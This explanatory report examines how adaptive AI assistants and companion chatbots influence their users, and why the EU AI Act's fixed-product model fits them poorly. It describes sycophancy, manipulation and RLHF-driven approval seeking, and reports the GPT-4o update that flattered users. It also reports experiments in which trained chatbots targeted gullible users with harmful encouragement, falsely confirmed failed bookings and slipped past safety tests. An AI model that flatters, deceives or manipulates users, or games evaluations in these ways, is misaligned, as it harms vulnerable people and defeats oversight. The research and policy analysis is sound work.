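# AI systems that adapt to and influence their users, and the strain on product regulation

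## Relationship-forming AI and the compliance model for fixed products

An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour towards a user changes after release, through retraining, new instructions, the conversation itself, or memory, which is stored information about the user that the system draws on in later conversations. Examples include general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many users come to trust these systems, confide in them and act on their advice. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, borrows its method from product safety law, under which a company shows before sale that a product meets certain requirements, then sells it in that form. This method fits AI systems badly when they change with each person who uses them.

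In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a payroll clerk moves to a new town for work and starts using a general assistant, with memory switched on, for spreadsheets and a job application. In the second week he mentions that he sleeps badly, and the assistant's first reply the next evening asks whether he slept any better. In the fifth week he asks whether to answer a call from his brother, with whom he fell out over money. The assistant gives reasons on both sides and adds that he can wait until he feels ready, and he waits. By the twelfth week he opens the app most nights around eleven, tells it things he tells nobody else, and consults it before making most decisions. He still has not called his brother. A reviewer who read any single message from the assistant would pass it, because the messages are polite and accurate, and a couple of them even suggest that he join a club.

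Several different things may be happening in those twelve weeks, and the terms for them are easily confused. Persuasion is any communication that aims to change what a person believes or does. If the clerk asks whether to apply for a supervisor's post and the reply gives him reasons to apply that he can check, that is persuasion, and there is nothing wrong with it. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. If he typed goodnight and the reply kept him there another hour by playing on his fear of lying awake alone, that would be manipulation.

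Dependence on a system is reliance that persists or grows even though it brings the user little benefit or some harm. Nobody can detect it by reading a message, because it depends on how the clerk's life goes over months. If the nightly conversations help him sleep and he is also getting to know people at work, he relies on the assistant without being dependent on it. If he sleeps no better and has stopped ringing his friends, he is dependent. This could happen even if no reply ever tried to persuade him of anything.

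Strategic influence is behaviour selected because of its effect on the user. The term does not imply consciousness or intent. The question about his sleep may have appeared simply because it was relevant. It may also have appeared because similar replies drew better ratings or longer conversations from earlier users, so training made them more frequent. The wording would be the same either way, so only the system's history could settle which explanation is correct. Likewise, the advice to wait until he feels ready could be sound, or it could be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

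Relational influence works through the trust, familiarity or attachment that develops in an ongoing relationship between a user and a system. For example, a user might treat a system's advice as one opinion from a piece of software in the first week, but follow the same advice after a month of conversations about his sleep and his job.

### How many people use AI this way

Estimates of relational use of general AI assistants differ by more than a factor of ten, largely because some count messages and others count people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships or personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, against 28.8% for practical guidance. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI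 Companions'* (2026), 27% of US adults who use the internet have significant social or emotional interactions with general assistants. A third of that group, or roughly 9% of adult internet users, consider the bot a friend. These figures are compatible. If the clerk sent fifty messages about spreadsheets for every one about his brother in his first month, only about 2% of his messages would be about a relationship, but he could still be among the 27%.

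The shares are higher among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup study, run with the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. The advice figure probably matters more for regulation, since an ordinary assistant starts to influence people's choices when it gives advice. Attachment varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though the study did not establish whether loneliness led them to AI or using AI made them lonelier. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, which seems at odds with the idea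 that only isolated people use AI this way.

Many people start using chatbots in childhood. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 US pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That category is broad enough that it would seem to include both a pupil who asks a chatbot about his grades before a chemistry test and one who has no one else to confide in. Pupils who turned to AI in emotional distress reported worse mental health, but here too the researchers could not say which came first.

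### Compliance for a product that stays the same

Product compliance follows a set order, and the AI Act's definitions match it closely. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives those definitions in their current form. The provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, first states the system's intended purpose, which is the use described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This purpose largely determines the risk class. A high-risk system then undergoes a conformity assessment, which checks before sale that it meets the legal requirements for its class. The provider also has to document the system, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds risk management, logging, human oversight and an entry in an EU database. After release, the system may need a new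 assessment if the provider makes a substantial modification, which is roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For as long as the system is on the market, the provider carries out post-market monitoring, collecting evidence of how it performs in use and correcting problems.

The clerk's assistant drops out of this sequence almost at once, because its provider describes it as a tool for writing, analysis and planning. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, classification depends on the intended purpose. A system whose purpose matches none of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive applications, cannot be high-risk under that list, and the provider makes this judgement before sale. Using a writing tool as a confidant might count as "reasonably foreseeable misuse" under the Act, but that does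 not change the tool's class.

If a provider advertised its assistant as someone to talk to at night, companionship would become part of the intended purpose, but it is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission's answers put "AI social companions" in the transparency class with other chatbots, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. A system that infers loneliness from what someone types falls outside the Act's category of emotion recognition, which covers only inferences from biometric data such as facial images.

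The sequence makes sense for an electric kettle. Every kettle off the production line is the same, so a laboratory can test a handful and draw conclusions about all of them. The laboratory can reproduce water, heat and a few years of wear, so its tests show how the kettle will behave in use. When a kettle burns someone, an engineer can look for the faulty thermostat. When the manufacturer switches to a different thermostat, it knows the date of the change and can send the new version back to the laboratory. The procedure assumes that the product is the same for every buyer, that its behaviour can be known before sale, that harm can be traced to a defect, and that changes happen at known times.

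The clerk's assistant strains every one of them. By the twelfth week it works from notes about him that no other customer's assistant has, so nobody could have tested the version he talks to. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which also makes testing before release less reliable. As for defects, the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning that leads to results such as death or serious harm to health, but twelve weeks of acceptable messages contain no obvious malfunction, and it is hard to say on which evening an incident took place. Dates are just as hard to establish, because Friday's assistant differs from Thursday's by one more conversation.

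The Act's drafters did account for systems that change. Their definition of an AI system includes the words "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Commission's position is that in principle "the evolution of an AI system does not have legal implications", but that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate such changes in their risk management. Nearly all of the Act's provisions for changing systems apply to the high-risk class, and most relationship-forming AI falls outside it.

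### The argument from slow harm

Yulu Pi, a researcher at the University of Duisburg-Essen, made the general objection in AIhub's *Governing the rise of interactive AI will require behavioral insights* (February 2026). Pi writes about AI that is relational (it builds continuing bonds with users), adaptive (it changes with their habits) and proactive (it suggests next steps unprompted). Pi argues that harm from such systems accumulates through sustained use. Someone who gets used to deferring to a productivity tool may slowly lose the capacity to decide alone. A wellness app that reads moods and offers comfort could exploit vulnerable users to keep them engaged. A one-off evaluation before release, or a fixed checkpoint later, catches sudden failures but misses slow effects. Pi doubts that better drafting would help much, because detailed rules date quickly and regulators apply broad principles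 unevenly when society has no settled norms for relationships between people and AI.

As a remedy, Pi proposes behavioural research that follows users for months or years and combines logs of their conversations with interviews and diaries. The findings would go into evidence reviews that researchers keep up to date. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority set a precedent by using behavioural experiments to learn how default settings shape people's choices and drawing on the results in competition policy.

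The core of the argument, that a week-long check cannot detect an effect that takes a year, is hard to dispute. But Pi's AIhub essay offers more possibilities than findings about whether such effects are common or serious. Pi also concedes that most laboratory studies last hours or weeks and that the system under study may be fundamentally different a month later. Those limits make it as hard for a regulator to prove slow harm as for a company to rule it out. Slow effects alone do not defeat product regulation. Medicines regulators have long dealt with side effects that take years to appear, although they can normally rely on the drug itself staying the same.

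Zhao and colleagues provide some experimental support. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Most participants (84.4%) named productivity as their most frequent use. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference persisted two weeks after they went back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). They also met more people in person. In written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. A reviewer of messages could not see that kind of effect, because it involves conversations with colleagues that never happen. However, the experiment shows only what happens when people stop for two weeks, not that harm builds up over a year. It also complicates Pi's emphasis on bonds, because the effect appeared among people who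 mostly wanted help with their work.

### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The Act sorts AI systems into four classes by risk. The highest class consists of nine banned practices, listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. High-risk systems go through the full sequence above. They are either systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and border control (Annex III), or AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I). The third class has transparency duties, and the fourth, which covers everything else, has no obligations. A separate chapter governs general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many different systems, so it covers the model underneath the clerk's assistant. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU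 AI Act* sets out when each part applies. Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the ninth, on AI-generated sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 and the transparency duties since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

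Those last two dates are settled law. The Annex III rules were originally due on 2 August 2026, and the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, press release *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council did so on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow such standards are presumed to comply, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published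 one standard, on quality management.

The delay makes little difference to the clerk's assistant, because the high-risk rules would not have applied to it in August 2026 anyway. The disclosure duty, the ban on harmful manipulation and the rules for the underlying model already apply. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) point out in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* that the EU's data protection law and its law on online platforms may also cover AI companions. The EU has no law specific to AI companions, and very few countries had proposed one when Negreiro and Anaç wrote in May 2026.

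## How a system adapts to its user and learns to seek approval

A chatbot's behaviour towards a user can change within seconds or over months. The quick changes do not alter the underlying model, which consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that stay fixed between rounds of training. Everything else that shapes a reply is text, which the provider's software passes to the model with the user's question.

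### From the conversation to retraining

A system adapts to its user fastest through the current conversation. Each time the payroll clerk sends a message, the software gives the model the exchange up to that point, and the model continues it. If he wrote at the start that he had slept three hours, he may get a gentler answer when he asks about overtime twenty minutes later. A new conversation starts without the earlier exchange unless the assistant has memory.

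Memory lets a system's adaptation to its user last beyond one conversation. The software adds some of its saved notes to the user's later questions, so a remark from the second week can still affect an answer in the twelfth. The provider designs this mechanism, but the content of the notes depends on what each user says.

The provider begins every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that covers things such as tone. The provider can rewrite it in an evening, and the change reaches every user at once. Some assistants, including ChatGPT, also let users add their own instructions.

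Comparison tests on live users usually take longer. In an A/B test, a provider gives a small group of users a candidate version and compares their reactions with those of people using the current one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company looks at for ChatGPT: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side replies, and usage patterns. The test doesn't change either version, but it helps the provider decide which one everyone gets. If the provider chooses a warmer version because people rate it higher, its warmth is strategic influence.

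Retraining is the slowest of the five routes and the only one that changes the model's weights. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, each with new training. When that training uses ratings, some users' reactions change the model for everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small number of malicious ratings from ordinary users can be enough to spread false information this way.

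### Same weights, different replies

A model with frozen weights can still treat two people differently, because it works out a probability for each possible reply from everything in front of it:

P(reply | instructions, memory, conversation, question)

Two users can put the same question to the same model, under the same instructions, and still be likely to get different answers, because the stored notes about them differ. Suppose the clerk types "My brother's ringing, should I pick up?" and his notes mention a quarrel over money and a dislike of confrontation. A reply like "wait until you feel ready" becomes more likely. If a colleague types the same words, but the notes about her mention that she was glad to make up with her sister, the system is more likely to tell her to answer. These differences can arise even when the provider can truthfully say that it has not changed the model in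 months.

There is a good case for this kind of adaptation. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a model trained on averaged ratings isn't suited to any individual user. If 60% of raters like blunt answers and 40% like careful ones, training on the average gives everyone blunt answers. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% for personalised models on one benchmark, and favours combining stored context with a small set of extra weights for each user. The clerk benefits when his assistant remembers which payroll software he uses, but the notes become a problem when they lead the model to agree with things it would otherwise have questioned.

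Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, looked for this effect in real chat histories. Thirty-eight US students used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, asking about 90 questions each. The researchers then had five models give advice on personal dilemmas, with and without each student's history, and used another model to judge whether the advice pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking. A memory profile of the student raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after an artificial conversation unrelated to the student, so in some models a long chat may be enough to increase agreement.

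Agreement is often the right response, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only inappropriate agreement, where a reply goes along with a claim that it should have corrected or questioned. They gave 14 models 3,298 test messages, each built around a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase appeared in every model and ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the user. The effect shrank to 3.9 points when the researchers put a long run of maths, science and coding questions between the profile and the message. The users were invented and the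 profile was placed where it increased inappropriate agreement most, so real memories, which are often sparse, may raise it less.

*PersistBench* (2026) classifies such failures by what the memory contains. A user's strongly held belief may bias the model's answer to an open question, and notes about how he sees himself may lead the model to flatter him. A claim to expertise can make the model defer to him. If the clerk once wrote that he understands money better than anyone in his family, a later answer about the quarrel might assume that his version of the accounts is correct.

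### The training loop

Stored notes explain why replies differ from user to user, but not why the difference so often runs towards agreement. One possible reason lies in how providers use ratings. The model replies, some users press thumbs up or thumbs down, and the provider trains the model so that replies like the approved ones become more likely. The new version goes out, collects new ratings, and the cycle starts again. In its simplest form, this loop pushes the model towards whatever maximises average approval:

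J = average over users u of a(u, y)

Here y is the reply that user u receives, and a(u, y) is the probability that u approves of it. A thumbs up counts the same whether the reply helped the user or merely pleased them.

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the consequences. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to do something that will harm them. The 2% who are vulnerable approve of encouragement 95% of the time and of honest advice 40% of the time. The other 98% approve of encouragement 30% of the time and of honest advice 75% of the time.

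| What the model does | Approval among the 2% | Approval among the 98% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice to everyone | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.743 |
| Encouragement to everyone | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.313 |
| Encouragement to the 2%, honest advice to the rest | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.754 |

Encouraging every user would sharply lower the ratings, and a provider would notice at once. The model scores best by encouraging the vulnerable users and being honest with the rest. It does not need to be certain who is vulnerable, because on these figures encouragement earns more approval than honesty whenever a user's messages suggest a greater than 45% chance that he belongs to the vulnerable 2%.

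A gain of 0.011 in average approval looks too small to matter, but training adjusts replies prompt by prompt, and the prompt includes whatever the user has revealed about himself. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard family of methods for training on people's preferences. Such training usually rewards approval and penalises drift away from the starting model. Its ideal result is

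new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes. The share of users who resemble this one does not appear in the formula. Suppose the starting model encourages harmful plans in 1% of its replies, whoever asks, and β is 10. With the approval rates above as rewards, encouragement rises from 1% to about 71% of replies to the vulnerable users, and falls to about 0.01% for everybody else. Real training only approximates this ideal, and a very small group may not supply enough ratings for the model to pick up the pattern.

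### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot repeatedly trained on user ratings would learn to manipulate or deceive users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other models played the users and gave the ratings. After each batch of conversations, the researchers retrained the chatbot with a method designed for single replies labelled good or bad, then repeated the process with the new version.

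There were four settings. In the therapy setting, users described something harmful they badly wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and approved when the chatbot supported them. In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to buy a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they had tried and enjoyed it. In the political setting, users liked to hear their own views.

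Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot began to encourage violence and drug use, and the advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of whatever the user was considering. The booking chatbot reported that failed bookings had gone through, or questioned whether the user really wanted to go to New York given the weather. The model already tended to agree with users on politics, and by the end it agreed with even their most extreme views.

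The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that most users were sensible and only 2% still rewarded encouragement. The background descriptions of that 2% suggested that they were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged these users and gave the others appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions no longer stated that the user was gullible, and the effect showed little sign of weakening when these users made up less than 2% of the total. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change.

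Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both backfired in part. First, they mixed conventional safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly, while scores on standard safety tests improved. Second, they used another model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations. But the chatbot then steered users away from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch and customers would find harder to complain about.

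The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This may not be evidence of a plan, because such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply. The behaviour is strategic influence whether or not the model planned it, because ratings selected it.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial assistants. The ratings came from models told what to approve of, and Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic. The main model was very small compared with today's assistants, although the effect also appeared in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. Conversations in the four settings lasted only one or two turns, and training on longer conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable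 to be informative. The experiment shows that the loop can produce targeting when some users reward it and leave recognisable cues, but it cannot show how many real users do both.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT.

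The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger and received them.

The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some worried about the change in tone, and some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns,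 and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. By Sunday, users' feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem plain. That night OpenAI rewrote the system prompt, which reduced the worst of the behaviour without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the system prompt is the fastest way for a provider to alter a model's behaviour for all users at once, but the law may not treat a new prompt as a new product.

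OpenAI's explanation changed over the following days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May said that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that there was no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the causes. The episode supports the general worry about training on users' ratings, but not the specific finding about a vulnerable 2%. The complaints came from all kinds of users, which is partly why OpenAI caught the problem within three days. If the model had behaved this way with only 2% of users, the averages might have stayed good for much longer.

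OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation. These two measures are less reassuring. Satisfaction after a month is still a form of approval, and the clerk might well be satisfied with an assistant that never brought up his brother.

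### How much comes from approval

The GPT-4o episode suggested that models become sycophantic because people like agreement and providers train on what people like. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had already found that some forms of sycophancy rose as training on preferences went on, while imitation of the user's mistakes showed no clear trend. Work from 2026 suggests that the explanation is only partly right.

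Shapira and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They examined reward models, which predict the replies that people will prefer and stand in for human raters during training. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies to those questions, sycophancy rose with the number of replies to choose from. On the remaining questions, the same procedure reduced sycophancy. Training on approval can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on whether raters reward correction.

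Human raters like agreement less than one might expect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed three public datasets of people's choices between replies, and calculated how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which records the choices of paid crowdworkers, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote. In Community Alignment, which used paid raters from five countries, it was only 1.5. Often the replies people preferred agreed with a correct claim. But when users made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

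That gap should worry anyone who trains models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Chatbot Arena voters, like ChatGPT users, judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement more when the same person writes the question and judges the answer, partly because people reward replies that share their mistakes. An outside rater has no stake in whether the clerk was right about the loan. But the datasets differ in other ways too, so the gap does not prove the conjecture.

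*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct challenge. It tested three small models for sycophancy at every stage of training, using copies their developers had released. Training typically begins with predicting text from the internet and elsewhere, followed by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then training on preferences. The tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

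Before preference training began, the models already scored at least 92% as high on every measure of sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the rise in protecting the user's self-image came during supervised fine-tuning, when one model, OLMo 3, went from 53% to 84%. OLMo 3's largest increase in echoing opinions came in a later stage that rewards answers a program can check, without anyone expressing approval. The fine-tuning data also contained 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference data.

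The study is good evidence that a model can become sycophantic without any thumbs-up ratings, but weaker evidence about commercial products. All three models are small, and their preference training used fixed sets of preferred and rejected replies, whereas Williams and Carroll's experiment kept collecting fresh ratings of the model's latest behaviour. Many of the example answers also came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so the three models could have learned to seek approval from those answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out.

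The two sets of findings fit together fairly well. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training on approval multiplies the model's existing probability of giving a sycophantic reply, so the change is small if that probability starts close to zero. Early training seems to produce the tendency, and ratings can then strengthen or weaken it. In April 2025, they seem to have strengthened it.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not reliably solve the problem. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from rules or other models, which would not inherit raters' biases. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy, some of the criteria rewarded agreement outright. Those for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".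 The researchers then trained copies of a small model on criteria for 20 such values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in these copies, against 36.9% in copies trained on the opposite criteria. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 points. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to cause trouble, and a random selection produced effects in both directions. A provider that wants its assistant to sound supportive has good reason to check what its judge rewards.

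### Current levels and remedies

Models differ widely in how sycophantic they are. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without any user profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so a regulator could not infer much about one assistant from tests of another. Averaged over the models, the rate was 34.2% when the message signalled that the user did not want to hear disagreement, and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. This resembles, in milder form, the targeting that Williams and colleagues produced, and it appears in models that people use. The result does not show that training on ratings caused the difference, but the difference matters whatever its cause, because people who resist correction are probably among those who most need it.

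Newer models are less sycophantic. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists results from preliminary live tests of GPT-5's main model, in which the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These are relative changes, so they do not show how much sycophancy remained. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to what the company calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Training only against agreement risks producing an assistant that talks people out of reasonable plans.

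Neither provider's figures show which change produced the improvement, but research suggests several places to intervene. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with the example answers, because much of the tendency is in place before anyone rates a reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would rebalance preference data to include enough cases where the preferred reply corrects the user. Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, and shifted that activity the opposite way as the model wrote. This lowered sycophancy by 5 to 11 points out of 100 on twenty test prompts, but only the largest reduction was clearly more than noise.

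Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement with false beliefs, just large enough to stop training from increasing the model's sycophancy. In the worked example, if encouragement counts as agreement with a false belief, the penalty for the vulnerable users is 0.55, exactly how much more they approve of encouragement than of honesty. Encouragement then stays at its original 1% instead of rising to 71%. Earlier work showed that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested their minimal version in full training. The penalty also requires software that can recognise when a user's belief is false and when a reply endorses it, which is feasible for a wrong date or a bad calculation but much harder for the clerk's belief that his brother ought to ring first.

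Memory needs a separate remedy because it affects responses after training has finished. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a system should summarise profiles differently, or leave them out, when a question calls for correction or disagreement. The assistant could keep using the clerk's profile to format his spreadsheets but set it aside when he asks whether he was right about the money. It would have to recognise which kind of question he was asking, which is harder if he asks both in the same message, as he may well do.

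## How conversation with AI changes beliefs and choices

Adapting replies to a user matters to regulators mainly if it changes what that user believes or does. Since 2025, researchers have measured such changes in large experiments. They typically give a model a position to argue, let it talk to thousands of people, and compare those people with others who read a text or chatted about something neutral. Nearly all of these experiments test models instructed to persuade, whereas the payroll clerk's assistant has no such instructions. The experiments show how conversation can affect people, but they don't establish how often ordinary assistants have these effects.

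### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It separately measured how often the model used manipulative techniques (propensity) and how far people's beliefs or actions changed as a result (efficacy). Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two health supplements.

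Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 and were then randomly assigned to a group. The "explicit steering" group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. The "non-explicit steering" group talked to a model that also had a hidden goal, but the researchers did not instruct it to manipulate and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group turned over flip cards with arguments that also favoured one side. Everyone then gave their view again and could act on it by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned at the end.

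Another model searched the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These rates are approximate, because the judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of examples chosen to be difficult. In other conversations, with simulated participants, 1.9% of replies contained a cue when the model just had to help the person decide, compared with 22.3% when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Giving a model a side to argue seems to be enough to cause some manipulation.

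The study reports its effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the finance task, 316 people under explicit steering moved at least halfway from their starting view to the extreme the model promoted, and 328 did not, so the odds were 316/328, or 0.96. Among people who read the cards, the odds were 99/489, or 0.20. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 4.76, where 1 would mean no difference. The shares of people who moved that far were 49% and 17%, so people under explicit steering were about 2.9 times as likely to do so, not 4.76 times.

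In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering, both compared with the cards. An asterisk marks a ratio that is statistically indistinguishable from 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view grew stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
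| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Committed money | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

More manipulation did not reliably produce more change. In the policy task, the only one where the researchers counted manipulative cues, explicit steering more than tripled the frequency of these cues but made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. Some cues may backfire. People changed less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations that maligned another group or cast doubt on outside sources. These are correlations, and a model might well appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

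The large ratios in finance partly reflect weak flip cards. The cards strengthened existing views in 17% of cases in finance, 47% in public policy and 58% in health. The explicitly steered chatbot did so in 49%, 56% and 59%, so by this measure it succeeded least often in finance. It did better in finance at getting people to change sides, which 65% did, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. In health, the cards were reviews from other users, which may have been unusually convincing, and participants found the chatbot repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training on health also held it back.

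Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so it is risky to use a study from one country as a release test for another. The efficacy figures count any change of mind, including change produced by good arguments, so they measure persuasion as a whole rather than manipulation alone.

### Political persuasion and the number of claims

Manipulative cues may explain little of the effect. Two large studies of political persuasion from 2025 point to the number of factual claims as an explanation.

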